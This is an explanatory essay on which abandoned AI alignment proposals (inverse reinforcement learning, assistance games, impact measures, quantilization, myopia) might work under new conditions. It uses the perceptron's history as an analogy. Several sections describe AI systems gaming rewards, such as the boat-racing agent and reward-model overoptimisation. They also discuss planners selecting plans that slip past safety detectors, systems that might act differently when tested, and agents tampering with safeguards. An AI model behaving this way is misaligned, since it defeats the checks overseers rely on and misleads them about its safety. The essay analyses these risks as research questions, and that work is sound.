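# Which abandoned AI alignment ideas could work under new conditions

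## Which alignment ideas were set aside, and when

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. It became its own field around 2015, and over the next five years researchers proposed many approaches, including machines that infer human values from behaviour, machines that stay uncertain about their own goal, penalties for side effects, and limits on how hard a system optimises or how far ahead it looks. Most of these proposals lost most of their researchers after about 2020, when large language models became the main route to more capable AI. Some may have flaws that no later system fixes, but others may have lacked only a component that nobody could build then and that is now readily available. Telling these apart requires some vocabulary, mostly from reinforcement learning.

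### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system, which the literature calls an agent, is in some state *s* (the position on a chessboard, say), takes an action *a* (a move) and receives a number *r*, the reward (perhaps 1 for a winning move and 0 for every other). The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, written π, and nowadays the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

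r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. It obeys a simple recursion, in which s′ is the state that follows and a′ is any action available there:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over a′

(If the next state depends on chance, one averages over the possible next states.) For example, a delivery robot at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 one step later, with no other rewards on either path. With γ = 0.9, the action values are 1 for left and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for right, so the robot goes right. With γ = 0.4, the value of going right is only 0.8, so it goes left. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

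An agent with a model of how its actions change the world can also plan. It tries out sequences of actions inside the model, adds up the reward each would bring, and carries out the one with the highest total.

### Rewards that miss the point

All of this assumes a reward that measures the right thing. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, on fire and colliding with other boats. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

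Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, schools judged mainly on test scores teach to the test, which makes the scores a worse measure of what pupils know.

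Some of this happens without any cunning. Suppose an option has true value V and is measured with error X, so the optimiser maximises the score U = V + X. If V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, the average true value of options with score u is u/2. An optimiser that searches until it finds a score of 4 has, on average, found a true value of 2 and an error of 2. This is harmless, since more searching still finds more value. But if the error is occasionally enormous and the true value is not, the highest scores are almost entirely error, and searching harder finds more error.

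### When the strongest systems played games

The best-known AI systems from 2015 to 2019 played games. DeepMind's Atari agent took the screen pixels as its state *s* and computed Q(s, a) for each joystick position. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero combined a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulated continuations for every move and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

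Such systems did not model people. A network trained on Go positions can estimate who is winning, but it cannot represent whether somebody would mind a broken vase. People who worried about more powerful successors therefore pictured an agent with a reward function written by an engineer and a planner that would pursue it relentlessly, and they looked for ways to fix the reward function or the planner.

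*Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 conference paper, is typical of the period. It addresses the problem that agents optimise the reward function they get, while designers underestimate how hard it is to write a good one. A designer checks that the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. When the agent later meets something new, such as a type of terrain the designer never thought of, the same reward may send it straight across. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations it was written for. A robot whose reward favours short routes over grass and dirt should not conclude that short routes over lava are just as good. This clever repair assumes that there is a reward function to reinterpret and a planner that will use it.

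### What language models changed

Language models start with a different kind of training, called pretraining, in which a neural network learns from a vast amount of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After "The capital of France is", a well-trained network puts most of its probability on "Paris". The text includes complaints, apologies, advice columns and court reports, and a network that predicts those well can also predict how people react when a robot breaks their vase, even though nobody gives it a list of human values. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could answer questions, translate and write simple code with no training beyond this.

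A pretrained model continues text; it does not reliably help anyone. To turn it into an assistant, developers mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had shown in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. (One of their robots learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.) For a language model it works like this:

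1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. This happens many thousands of times.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R, such that the probability of a person preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73.
3. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives at the end of the answer.
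4. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows with the average log-ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and those of a base distribution, here the outputs of the model before this stage. It keeps the policy from drifting too far.

The reward model is only a measure of what people prefer, so Goodhart's law applies to it. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer longer ones, the language model learns to pad its answers. The method still worked well enough to become the field's dominant one. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

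The shift to language models made the older safety proposals harder to apply. An engineer in 2017 who wanted to penalise side effects knew which term of the reward function to change, and could expect the planner to act on the change. A language model's reward is used only during training. The trained network produces tokens, and no line of its code states a goal or calls a planner. But language models also supplied some of what the proposals had lacked, above all a usable predictor of human preferences and a large stock of ordinary human behaviour to use as a reference. Reinforcement learning, at first a small final step in training, soon took on a larger role. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have used it at length to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and increasingly on tasks with many steps, which makes the systems look rather more like the agents that people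 worried about in 2017.

### The proposals

Five ideas from the earlier period matter most here.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of **inverse reinforcement learning** in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as inferring a reward function R from a policy π. This requires a model of how the two are related, for instance that the person being observed always acts optimally.

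Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced **assistance games** in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL). In these games, a human and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. A participant in the forum discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* recalls that a large part of the appeal was the claim that a machine unsure of the true reward would defer to people and, for example, let them shut it down.

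An **impact measure** is a number for how much an agent changes its surroundings, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein described "low impact" AI in 2017. Over the next two years, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind and Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, developed formulas for measuring impact and tested them in small grid worlds.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed **quantilization** in 2015. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the best 1 percent of the things a person might have done, instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value.

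**Myopia.** A myopic system optimizes only for the present step or episode, so in theory it would not accept a worse result now to gain influence later. In 2014, Paul Christiano suggested that an agent might choose each action by its overseer's approval, with the overseer judging in advance how good the action looks for the long run. From 2019, Evan Hubinger and Abram Demski studied myopia as a safety property in itself.

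### "Approximately abandoned"

Cleo Nardo, who writes on an online forum for alignment researchers, asked there which alignment ideas people had "approximately abandoned", and offered a list to start with:

- impact measures
- safe optimisers, such as quantilizers
- market-making, in which models trade on the answer to a question, and move its price by bringing evidence, until the price settles
- STEM AI, a system that learns science and engineering and as little as possible about people
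- microscope AI, a model that nobody runs as an agent, and whose knowledge people extract by studying its insides
- CIRL

Nardo noted that market-making had never gone beyond a single post. The ideas on the list date from the language-model years. In one reply, a commenter suggests another abandoned idea, legal thresholds on training compute of around 10²⁶ operations, a figure regulators first adopted in late 2023.

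A reader asked whether Nardo meant "correctly abandoned" or only that people had stopped working on the ideas. The answer was the latter. Researchers drop ideas because they are refuted, but also because funding moves, students graduate, or a new kind of system makes the old test problems seem dated. Whether they were right to stop, and whether their reasons still hold, has to be settled separately for each idea.

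The people who replied disagreed even on the facts. One expected most developers to turn to something like microscope AI once a training run looked seriously dangerous. Another thought market-making was no more abandoned than debate or amplification, two better-known schemes for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, because all three have proved hard to get working. A third called CIRL "basically the right idea" but said it was hard to make robust when its assumptions about people are wrong, and agreed that hardly anyone pursues it. One reply suggested that developers now practise quantilization and myopia by accident. The list omits inverse reinforcement learning, though CIRL is built on it.

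Arb Research, a consultancy, publishes an annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety, which gives broader evidence of what the field is doing than a forum thread does. For the 2025 edition, the third, the compilers went through every alignment preprint and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and sorted about 800 links into research agendas. They say they spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public material, which favours work that is easily written up as papers.

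Several of the old ideas are similar to current agendas in the review. One agenda tries to avoid Goodhart's law by having systems satisfice (settle for good enough) rather than maximise, which is also the idea behind quantilization. Another formalises how an assistant should learn a person's preferences when it is uncertain and sees only part of the situation, which is close to the problem CIRL posed. Work on robust reinforcement learning includes "provable inverse reward learning" and pessimistic agents, which stay cautious where they know little. "Scientist AI", a plan for powerful models that predict and explain without acting, shares its main hope with microscope AI, which the review also lists as a cross-reference under research on how systems form concepts. So these old ideas have not been abandoned entirely, though some of the current work keeps the original mechanism and some addresses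 only the original concern.

None of these agendas comes near the mainstream in size. Most of the large AI companies have post-training teams working on what Arb Research call iterative alignment, which means nudging a pretrained model towards better behaviour by optimising its outputs. Arb estimate that these teams amount to the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". Their review lists the assumptions behind this work, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that a model will find it hard to deceive its overseers at the first attempt, and that training will not produce an optimiser inside the model with aims of its own. Much of the older work began from the worry that such assumptions would fail.

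## What revived machine learning methods do and do not show

Some abandoned machine learning ideas were later revived. Most researchers gave up on artificial neural networks in the late 1960s, but today every large language model is one. The decline had several causes, including a theorem that still holds, a guess that turned out to be wrong and a shortage of money that has since ended.

### What a single unit cannot compute

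The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns to sort images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 version, which had a "retina" of 20 × 20 input units, 512 detectors that each took input from at most 40 of those units, and 8 output units. Training changed only the connections from the detectors to the output units.

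Each output unit was a threshold unit. It multiplied every input by a weight, added up the results, and produced 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is 1 exactly when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

Whenever the output was wrong, the learning rule shifted the weights of the active inputs slightly to bring the output closer to the correct answer. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this rule eventually finds correct weights if any exist.

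For some tasks they do not. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The unit has to get four cases right, and each case puts a condition on the weights:

- inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- inputs 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ > θ
- inputs 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ > θ
- inputs 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so a faster computer or more training data would not help.

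One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives a network in which this hidden unit, h, is 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the output is 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
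| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit detects the one case that the output unit would get wrong, and cancels it.

### The theorem and the guess

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert, the perceptron's best-known critics, studied machines in which many detectors each process a limited part of an image and a single threshold unit combines their weighted outputs. They had to limit the detectors because otherwise one detector could compute the whole answer by itself, leaving nothing to prove.

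Parity is whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even. With two points, it is exclusive-or. They showed that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors takes input from every point of the image.

Another concerns connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Here each detector covers only a small patch. Take a long figure in separate pieces, where a certain change at either end joins the pieces but making both changes leaves the figure in pieces again. Let S be the total evidence for "connected" in the original figure, minus the threshold. If the figure is long enough, no detector covers both ends, so the left change adds *a* to the total and the right change adds *b*, whether or not the other end is changed. The machine classifies all four figures correctly only if S ≤ 0, S + a > 0, S + b > 0 and S + a + b ≤ 0. These are the exclusive-or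 inequalities again, with S in place of −θ, and they fail for the same reason.

These theorems from 1969 still hold, for a perceptron of any size. But they apply only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights on top of limited detectors. As Rumelhart and colleagues point out, Minsky and Papert knew that a layer of hidden units removes the obstacle. They had no theorem about whether networks with hidden layers could learn, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

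O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the guess the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, since readers were invited to prove it wrong. The larger mistake was to treat the guess as though the theorems supported it. Papert (1988) later wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less".

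Some researchers said at the time that Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover more complicated networks. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, complained in 1970 that the pair had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure. He also argued that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. Bernard Widrow, who ran another neural network group, considered the proofs irrelevant because his group was already working with more complicated networks. They were right about the theorems' limits, but they did not know how to train the networks that the theorems left out.

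### What was missing

The perceptron's learning rule compares a unit's output with the right answer. The training data supply a right answer for the output unit but not for hidden units, so when the network makes a mistake, it is unclear which hidden units should change. One could use calculus to find how much the error would fall if a given weight changed slightly, but this does not work with threshold units. A slight change usually has no effect on a threshold unit's output, and at the threshold the output jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and infinite at one point.

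Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used units with a smooth response instead. In most of the experiments in the version that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986, a unit with total input *n* produces o = 1 / (1 + e^(−n)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and has slope o(1 − o). Training then takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the output. The backward pass gives every unit an error signal δ, starting from the output, where t is the correct answer:

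- output unit: δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o)
- hidden unit: δ = o(1 − o) · (the sum of each later unit's δ times the weight of the connection to it)

Each weight then changes in proportion to the δ of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity coming in through that weight. For example, if the correct answer is 1 and the network produces 0.6, the output unit's δ is 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096. A hidden unit with output 0.5 and a connection of weight −2 to that output unit gets δ = 0.25 × (−2 × 0.096) = −0.048. The negative sign means this hidden unit should have been less active, so the weights from its active inputs go down.

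The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, which makes the method (now called backpropagation) practical for large networks. Unlike the perceptron's learning rule, it is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, because training can get stuck at weights that no small change improves. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams said they had no definitive answer to this problem, but their simulations made them optimistic. The idea did not depend on one unusually clever group, since David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently reached similar methods by 1985.

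Money was also short. Rosenblatt's main funder, and perhaps his only one, was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, a former official there, told Olazaran that the office could offer around 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, which Rosenblatt never obtained. Funding for a third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out in 1966, and its members went on to build a robot. Widrow had moved into signal processing, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Olazaran concludes that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling, and that the argument ended because one side ran out of allies and resources. That conclusion is too strong for the theorems, which no amount of funding would have overturned, but it fits the guess about hidden layers well.

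Even with backpropagation, neural networks needed another 26 years to take over image recognition. The turning point was AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto that won a major competition in 2012. It had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its designers improved on the networks of the 1980s in several ways, but they still trained it by backpropagation. The biggest changes were that enough labelled photographs now existed and that two graphics processors made for video games could do the training in about a week. A commenter in the forum discussion *the perceptron controversy* doubts that neural networks could have arrived 20 years earlier even if researchers had persisted, because the chips would probably have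 been unaffordable.

### What a careful reader could have noticed

The proofs in *Perceptrons* assume a single layer of adjustable weights, so they give no reason to avoid networks with two. A careful reader could have seen this in 1975. Checking what a proof assumes is useful in alignment too. For example, a theorem that nobody can infer a person's values from behaviour alone leaves open what someone could infer from behaviour combined with other evidence.

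Such a reader could also have named the missing input, a learning rule for hidden units, because Minsky and Papert named it themselves. This matters because "it needs more work" is true of nearly every failed idea. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard from researchers who said they only needed one more year and another million dollars. Supporters of an idea have a better case if they can say which input is missing and how the idea would use it than if they only ask for more time.

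It would have been harder to judge whether the missing input would ever become available. Computation was getting cheaper every year regardless of progress in neural network research, and the video game industry later paid for the development of graphics processors. Nobody could have predicted the discovery of the learning rule from a similar trend. An idea is a better prospect if it needs something whose price is falling than if it needs a new insight.

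In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalises from cases like this. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. He says researchers keep planning as though the amount of computation were fixed, so they build in human knowledge, which helps for a while and then loses to a simpler method on a much faster machine. Minsky and Papert had argued almost the opposite, that learning at a useful speed required a good deal of built-in structure. They observed that making a perceptron larger or running it longer seldom helped much. That was correct for the machines of the 1960s, and more computation helps only when the method can use it.

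DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the lesson to apply. This is a serious difficulty for alignment because search and learning both need a score to optimize. Go and sets of labelled photographs have one, but nobody can write down a score for whether an AI system does what its users would want after careful thought. More computation makes it easier to raise any score, including a bad one.

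Sutton's lesson suggests that the better method wins in the end, but Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, is less confident. In her terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. A good idea that suits no existing machine can look like a failure for decades. Hooker expects this to get worse as chips become more specialised, since it costs more to pursue anything they were not designed for. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of chips optimised for transformers, the design behind current language models. These chips could lead researchers to neglect other designs, even ones that would be better in the long run. Safety proposals written for agents with an explicit planner may have been neglected in a similar way once most of the field's equipment and staff had moved to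 language models.

But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, instead of waiting for it. Doing so also gives manufacturers a reason to produce the hardware. This approach works best for methods that somebody expects to sell.

Famous revivals are also a selected sample. Hardly anyone writes the history of ideas that were never revived, so we can't use the famous cases to estimate how often abandoned ideas return.

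### Why a safety method is a harder case

Anyone could check AlexNet's success, because the network was meant to label photographs correctly and the competition measured how often it did. A safety method is harder to judge, because it is meant to work on systems more capable than those available for testing. If it performs well today, either the method is sound or the tested system is not yet capable of getting around it.

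A toy calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that one in a million of the plans a system could come up with is harmful but gets past a safeguard, and that these plans also earn the highest scores. A system that draws *n* plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score will choose a harmful plan with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

For the same safeguard, this is about 0.01 percent with n = 100, 63 percent with n = 1 million, and above 99.99 percent with n = 10 million. With n = 100, a test with a thousand trials would probably find nothing wrong.

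The safeguard might improve as well. If it relies on a model of human preferences, a larger model should make fewer mistakes. Suppose the rate of harmful plans that get through falls tenfold, to one in ten million, while *n* rises from 1 million to 100 million. The system now comes across ten such plans on average instead of one, and the risk rises from 63 percent to more than 99.99 percent. If the rate had fallen a thousandfold, the risk would have dropped to about 10 percent. So we need to know whether a component improves faster than the pressure on it grows, not just whether it improves with scale. Image recognition in 2012 did not face this problem, because photographs do not change in response to a better classifier. The calculation also understates the risk from a system trained against the safeguard, because it assumes that plans are drawn at random, whereas training reinforces the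 plans that get through.

Another difference is demand. After AlexNet won, companies adopted neural networks quickly because they wanted better image recognition. A method that makes a system do less, or do it more slowly, has no such market. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread partly because it made language models more useful as well as better behaved. Proposals that offer only restraint are closer to Rosenblatt's position in the 1960s, when, as Denicoff recalled, he had no large practical payoff to offer funders. Developers may not adopt these proposals even if the missing component becomes available.

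One reasonable reply to the worry about testing is that present systems can already defeat many safeguards, and researchers can study how they do it. Even the boat-racing agent of 2016 found a flaw in its reward that its designers had missed. Testers can also build a safeguard from a weak model, instruct a much stronger one to get round it, and see what happens as the gap in capability widens. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI ran a similar experiment on reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language model outputs against the small models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The large model's score reached a higher peak when the imitators were larger.

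Experiments like this make the comparison with AlexNet fairer to safety methods. A trend across several model sizes is much better evidence than one success at one size. Applying the trend to more capable systems is still extrapolation, and the trend could break if such a system recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently during the test.

Minsky and Papert similarly complained that the experiments of their day did not account for limits that would appear as soon as anyone scaled up a small model. They calculated some of those limits in advance. Their connectedness theorem applies even to a perceptron with a billion detectors, which nobody had built. A theorem supporting a safety method could also apply to future systems, but only as long as its premises held. One premise might be that the system cannot tamper with the safeguard, which is easy to satisfy in a grid world but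 much harder to guarantee for an agent that can write and run its own code.

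## Four reasons an idea can fail, and how to tell them apart

Most alignment proposals have the form "method M, given assumptions A, secures safety property P, with drawbacks C." In an invented example, a planner produces plans, a detector marks each one as harmful or harmless, and the system carries out the highest-scoring plan marked harmless. M is filtering out the plans marked harmful, A is the assumption that the detector makes no mistakes, and P is that the system never causes serious harm. C is the extra computing time plus the value of any good plans that the filter blocks.

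A proposal in this form can fail in four ways. The classification is this reference's own, since the field has no standard one.

- Failure of conditions: A does not hold, because something the method needs is missing. For example, nobody can build an accurate enough detector.
- Failure in principle: M does not secure P even when every component is as good as it could possibly be.
- Failure of relevance: M secures P, but P does not reduce the danger that prompted the idea. The filter might make household robots safe when people were worried about systems that design weapons.
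- Failure of cost: M secures P, but C is so high that developers do not adopt it.

The form has to include what we would give up, because many safety properties are easy to get if there is no limit on that. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out that we can avoid a takeover by superintelligent AI by never building any, or by locking it in a box and never interacting with it.

Better technology can cure a failure of conditions and sometimes a failure of cost. It cannot cure a failure in principle, and a failure of relevance goes away only if the danger changes. Four questions help to find out which failure an abandoned idea suffered from:

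1. Suppose somebody supplies a perfect version of every missing component. Does the objection survive?
2. Does the obstacle shrink or grow as systems become more capable?
3. If the objection rests on an impossibility theorem, what are the theorem's premises? Which one would the proposed revival drop, and is dropping it realistic?
4. Does the returning version keep the original mechanism and the original safety claim?

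### Supplying the missing component

A plan filter whose detector judges every plan correctly would answer the objection that detectors make mistakes, but it could still cause harm. Suppose two copies of the system run at the same time, each with its own filter. One plans to delete a company's backups to save space, which is harmless because the originals are intact. The other plans to wipe the main disk and reinstall everything, which is harmless because there are backups. Each detector evaluates only its own copy's plan and correctly labels it harmless. Both plans go ahead, and the company loses its data.

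The filter fails on conditions because nobody has the detector it needs. It also fails in principle, because even a perfect judge of single plans cannot prevent harm that comes from combinations of plans. Someone who noticed only the first problem would overestimate how much a detector would help.

An objection that survives this test does not always show that the idea fails in principle. If the filter now achieves P, the remaining objection must be that P is irrelevant or that the filter's drawbacks are too great.

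Alignment researchers have used versions of this test for years. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, johnswentworth (2020) argues that computing power and data are getting cheaper so quickly that we may as well treat them as free, and that the hard problems are the ones that would remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, makes a similar argument in *Unbounded analysis*: a problem that nobody can solve with infinite computing power certainly can't be solved with less. He uses the example of chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching through every legal continuation, which no real computer could do. It took 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, so passing the test is a poor guide to how soon an idea will work.

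An idea can also pass the test unfairly if we grant it a component that hides the unsolved problem. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher whose chess program relies on "the ideal goodness of each move" and who never says how to compute it. A "perfect detector of harmful plans" seems to have the same flaw, because anyone who could define harm exactly would already have solved much of the alignment problem. We should therefore grant only components with a definite task, such as a detector that predicts what ten engineers would conclude after studying a plan for a week. Defining the task this way reveals a new objection, that some harmful plans would fool the engineers.

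Assuming that components are perfect can also hide how good they need to be. Suppose the filter consults a chain of 100 simulated reviewers, each relying on the one before. If each is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent each, it is about 99 percent. In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant warns about errors that multiply in this way when a system stacks many predictions of people on top of each other. An idea that works with perfect components but fails with very good ones still fails because its conditions aren't met, and they may never be.

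### Whether the obstacle shrinks

Garrabrant also considers a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes more powerful relative to the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. As with the safeguard in the earlier calculation, the outcome depends on which side improves faster.

*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to measure such differences, though for comparing a model's performance in different settings and not for safety filters in particular. The method divides the error in one setting by the error in another and fits a curve to the ratio as training compute increases:

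error ratio = k · (compute)ᵇ

Here k and b are constants estimated from the data. The gap narrows with scale if b is negative and widens if b is positive.

Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of ordinary harmful plans and 10 percent of those that a planner has selected to get past it. With 100 times the compute, the miss rates fall to 0.1 percent and 5 percent. The larger detector is better on both kinds of plan, but the ratio between the miss rates has risen from 10 to 50, so b is about 0.35. A test on ordinary plans now understates the miss rate on selected plans by a factor of 50 instead of 10, and developers who rely on that test will trust the detector more than they should.

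Whether an obstacle shrinks as models grow can depend on how developers train them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports experiments with attacks on several families of language models. Without explicit safety training, larger models did not consistently resist attacks better than smaller ones. But they learned more from each example when researchers trained them on attacks.

The most extreme form of the question is Yudkowsky's *Omni Test*, which is whether an AI system would still be safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. A plan filter with a single exploitable gap would fail. The test is too strict for a method that only has to work on moderately capable systems, as long as the method's safety claim includes that limit. Garrabrant worries about proposals that don't work at every scale, but accepts that people may have to depend on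 some of them and be careful not to use them beyond the scale at which they work.

New conditions can also remove something an idea depends on. The plan filter needs a plan to read. AlphaZero's search produces one, but a language model may write out a plan and then do something else, or act without writing one. Language models may therefore have improved the detector while removing what it was supposed to inspect. Anyone proposing to revive an idea has to recheck all its assumptions, including the ones that used to hold.

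### Reading an impossibility theorem

Suppose the plans are computer programs, and the detector D must give a correct answer for every possible program. Someone can then write a program T that runs D on T's own code. If D marks T harmless, T does something harmful. If D marks T harmful, T stops and does nothing. Either way D is wrong, so no such detector can exist on any computer. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys many theorems and conjectures about the limits of AI, including a closely related one about recognising in advance whether a superintelligence will harm people.

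The theorem question has to be separate from the question about perfect components because we can easily assume a perfect detector in a thought experiment without noticing that nobody could ever build one.

The proof has three premises: D covers every program, it always gives an answer, and it never makes a mistake in either direction. The third is the easiest to relax, by allowing D to block some harmless programs. Suppose D marks a program harmful unless it finds a proof that the program is harmless. It then blocks T, which stops without doing any damage, so the only loss is one harmless program. The theorem allows a filter like this, so the idea does not fail in principle, and whether it is practical depends on how many useful programs have such a proof.

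False alarms could still be a serious problem. Suppose 100 plans in a million are harmful, and a cautious detector catches all of them but also blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 plans. If people review every blocked plan, they spend about 99 percent of their time on false alarms.

Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that logical theorems of this kind rule out only 100 percent guarantees. They also point out that one proof that people cannot control advanced AI would also apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a person trying to control himself. A proof with that consequence probably uses too strict a definition of control.

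For some theorems, it is harder to find a premise that one could realistically drop. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an AI system that advises a defender and an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed. They prove that three things cannot all be true:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
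- Both of them can read the same advice.

The attacker in this model can solve any problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. He works out the defender's best strategy from the advice, and in almost all games of this type he can then find his own best strategy by solving such a system.

Each way to avoid the theorem's conclusion has a practical difficulty. Developers could stop giving everyone the same advice by vetting users, as they already do for some of the most capable models, or the AI could ask questions that only a real defender would answer well. But an attacker will imitate a defender if the advice is valuable enough, which makes the two hard to distinguish. Developers could instead make the advice less precise, but they may refuse because, as Mattsson and colleagues note, competition pushes them to make their systems as useful as possible.

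*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) draws much broader conclusions from such theorems, claiming to eliminate whole classes of alignment research. One of these is training a model to follow written principles, which the paper says "requires universal approximation", the ability to match any continuous function as closely as one likes. But a system that follows a few pages of principles only has to handle the situations it meets, so the premise needs a much better defence.

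In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that alignment rests on a logical contradiction. He says we use machine learning because we cannot list every safety rule, yet making it safe requires examples that only such a list could generate. But people can often recognise a harmful action without having a rule for it, which is how they supply training data now. Yao also claims that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. If he is right, that is a reason not to expect one fast procedure for all policies, but developers may still be able to design particular policies that are easy to check.

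### When the goal changes

An idea that fails "in principle" always fails relative to a stated goal. The plan filter cannot guarantee that the system never causes serious harm, but a good enough detector might guarantee that no single plan causes serious harm by itself. Dardashti (2021) explains in *No-Go Theorems* that, in physics, a proof that rules out a goal does not automatically rule out a weaker one.

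A second model by Mattsson and colleagues illustrates this. Here the AI knows which of four equally likely situations is the real one, while the defender and the attacker do not. If the AI tells both of them everything, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the situation only in the two cases where knowing it favours the defender, her average rises to 3/4 and the attacker's falls to 1/4. Telling both players everything does not help her, but telling them selected facts does. (This works in some games and not in others.)

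Weakening P helps only if the weaker goal is still worth reaching. If most of the danger comes from combinations of plans, a guarantee about single plans achieves very little, and the idea then fails for lack of relevance instead of failing in principle.

### Objections that only looked final

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must have a person hidden inside it. He was right about that machine, but he also thought he could prove that no machine would ever play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, whereas nothing on a chessboard determines the next move. He lacked the idea of searching through possible moves, and he mistook that missing component for an impossibility.

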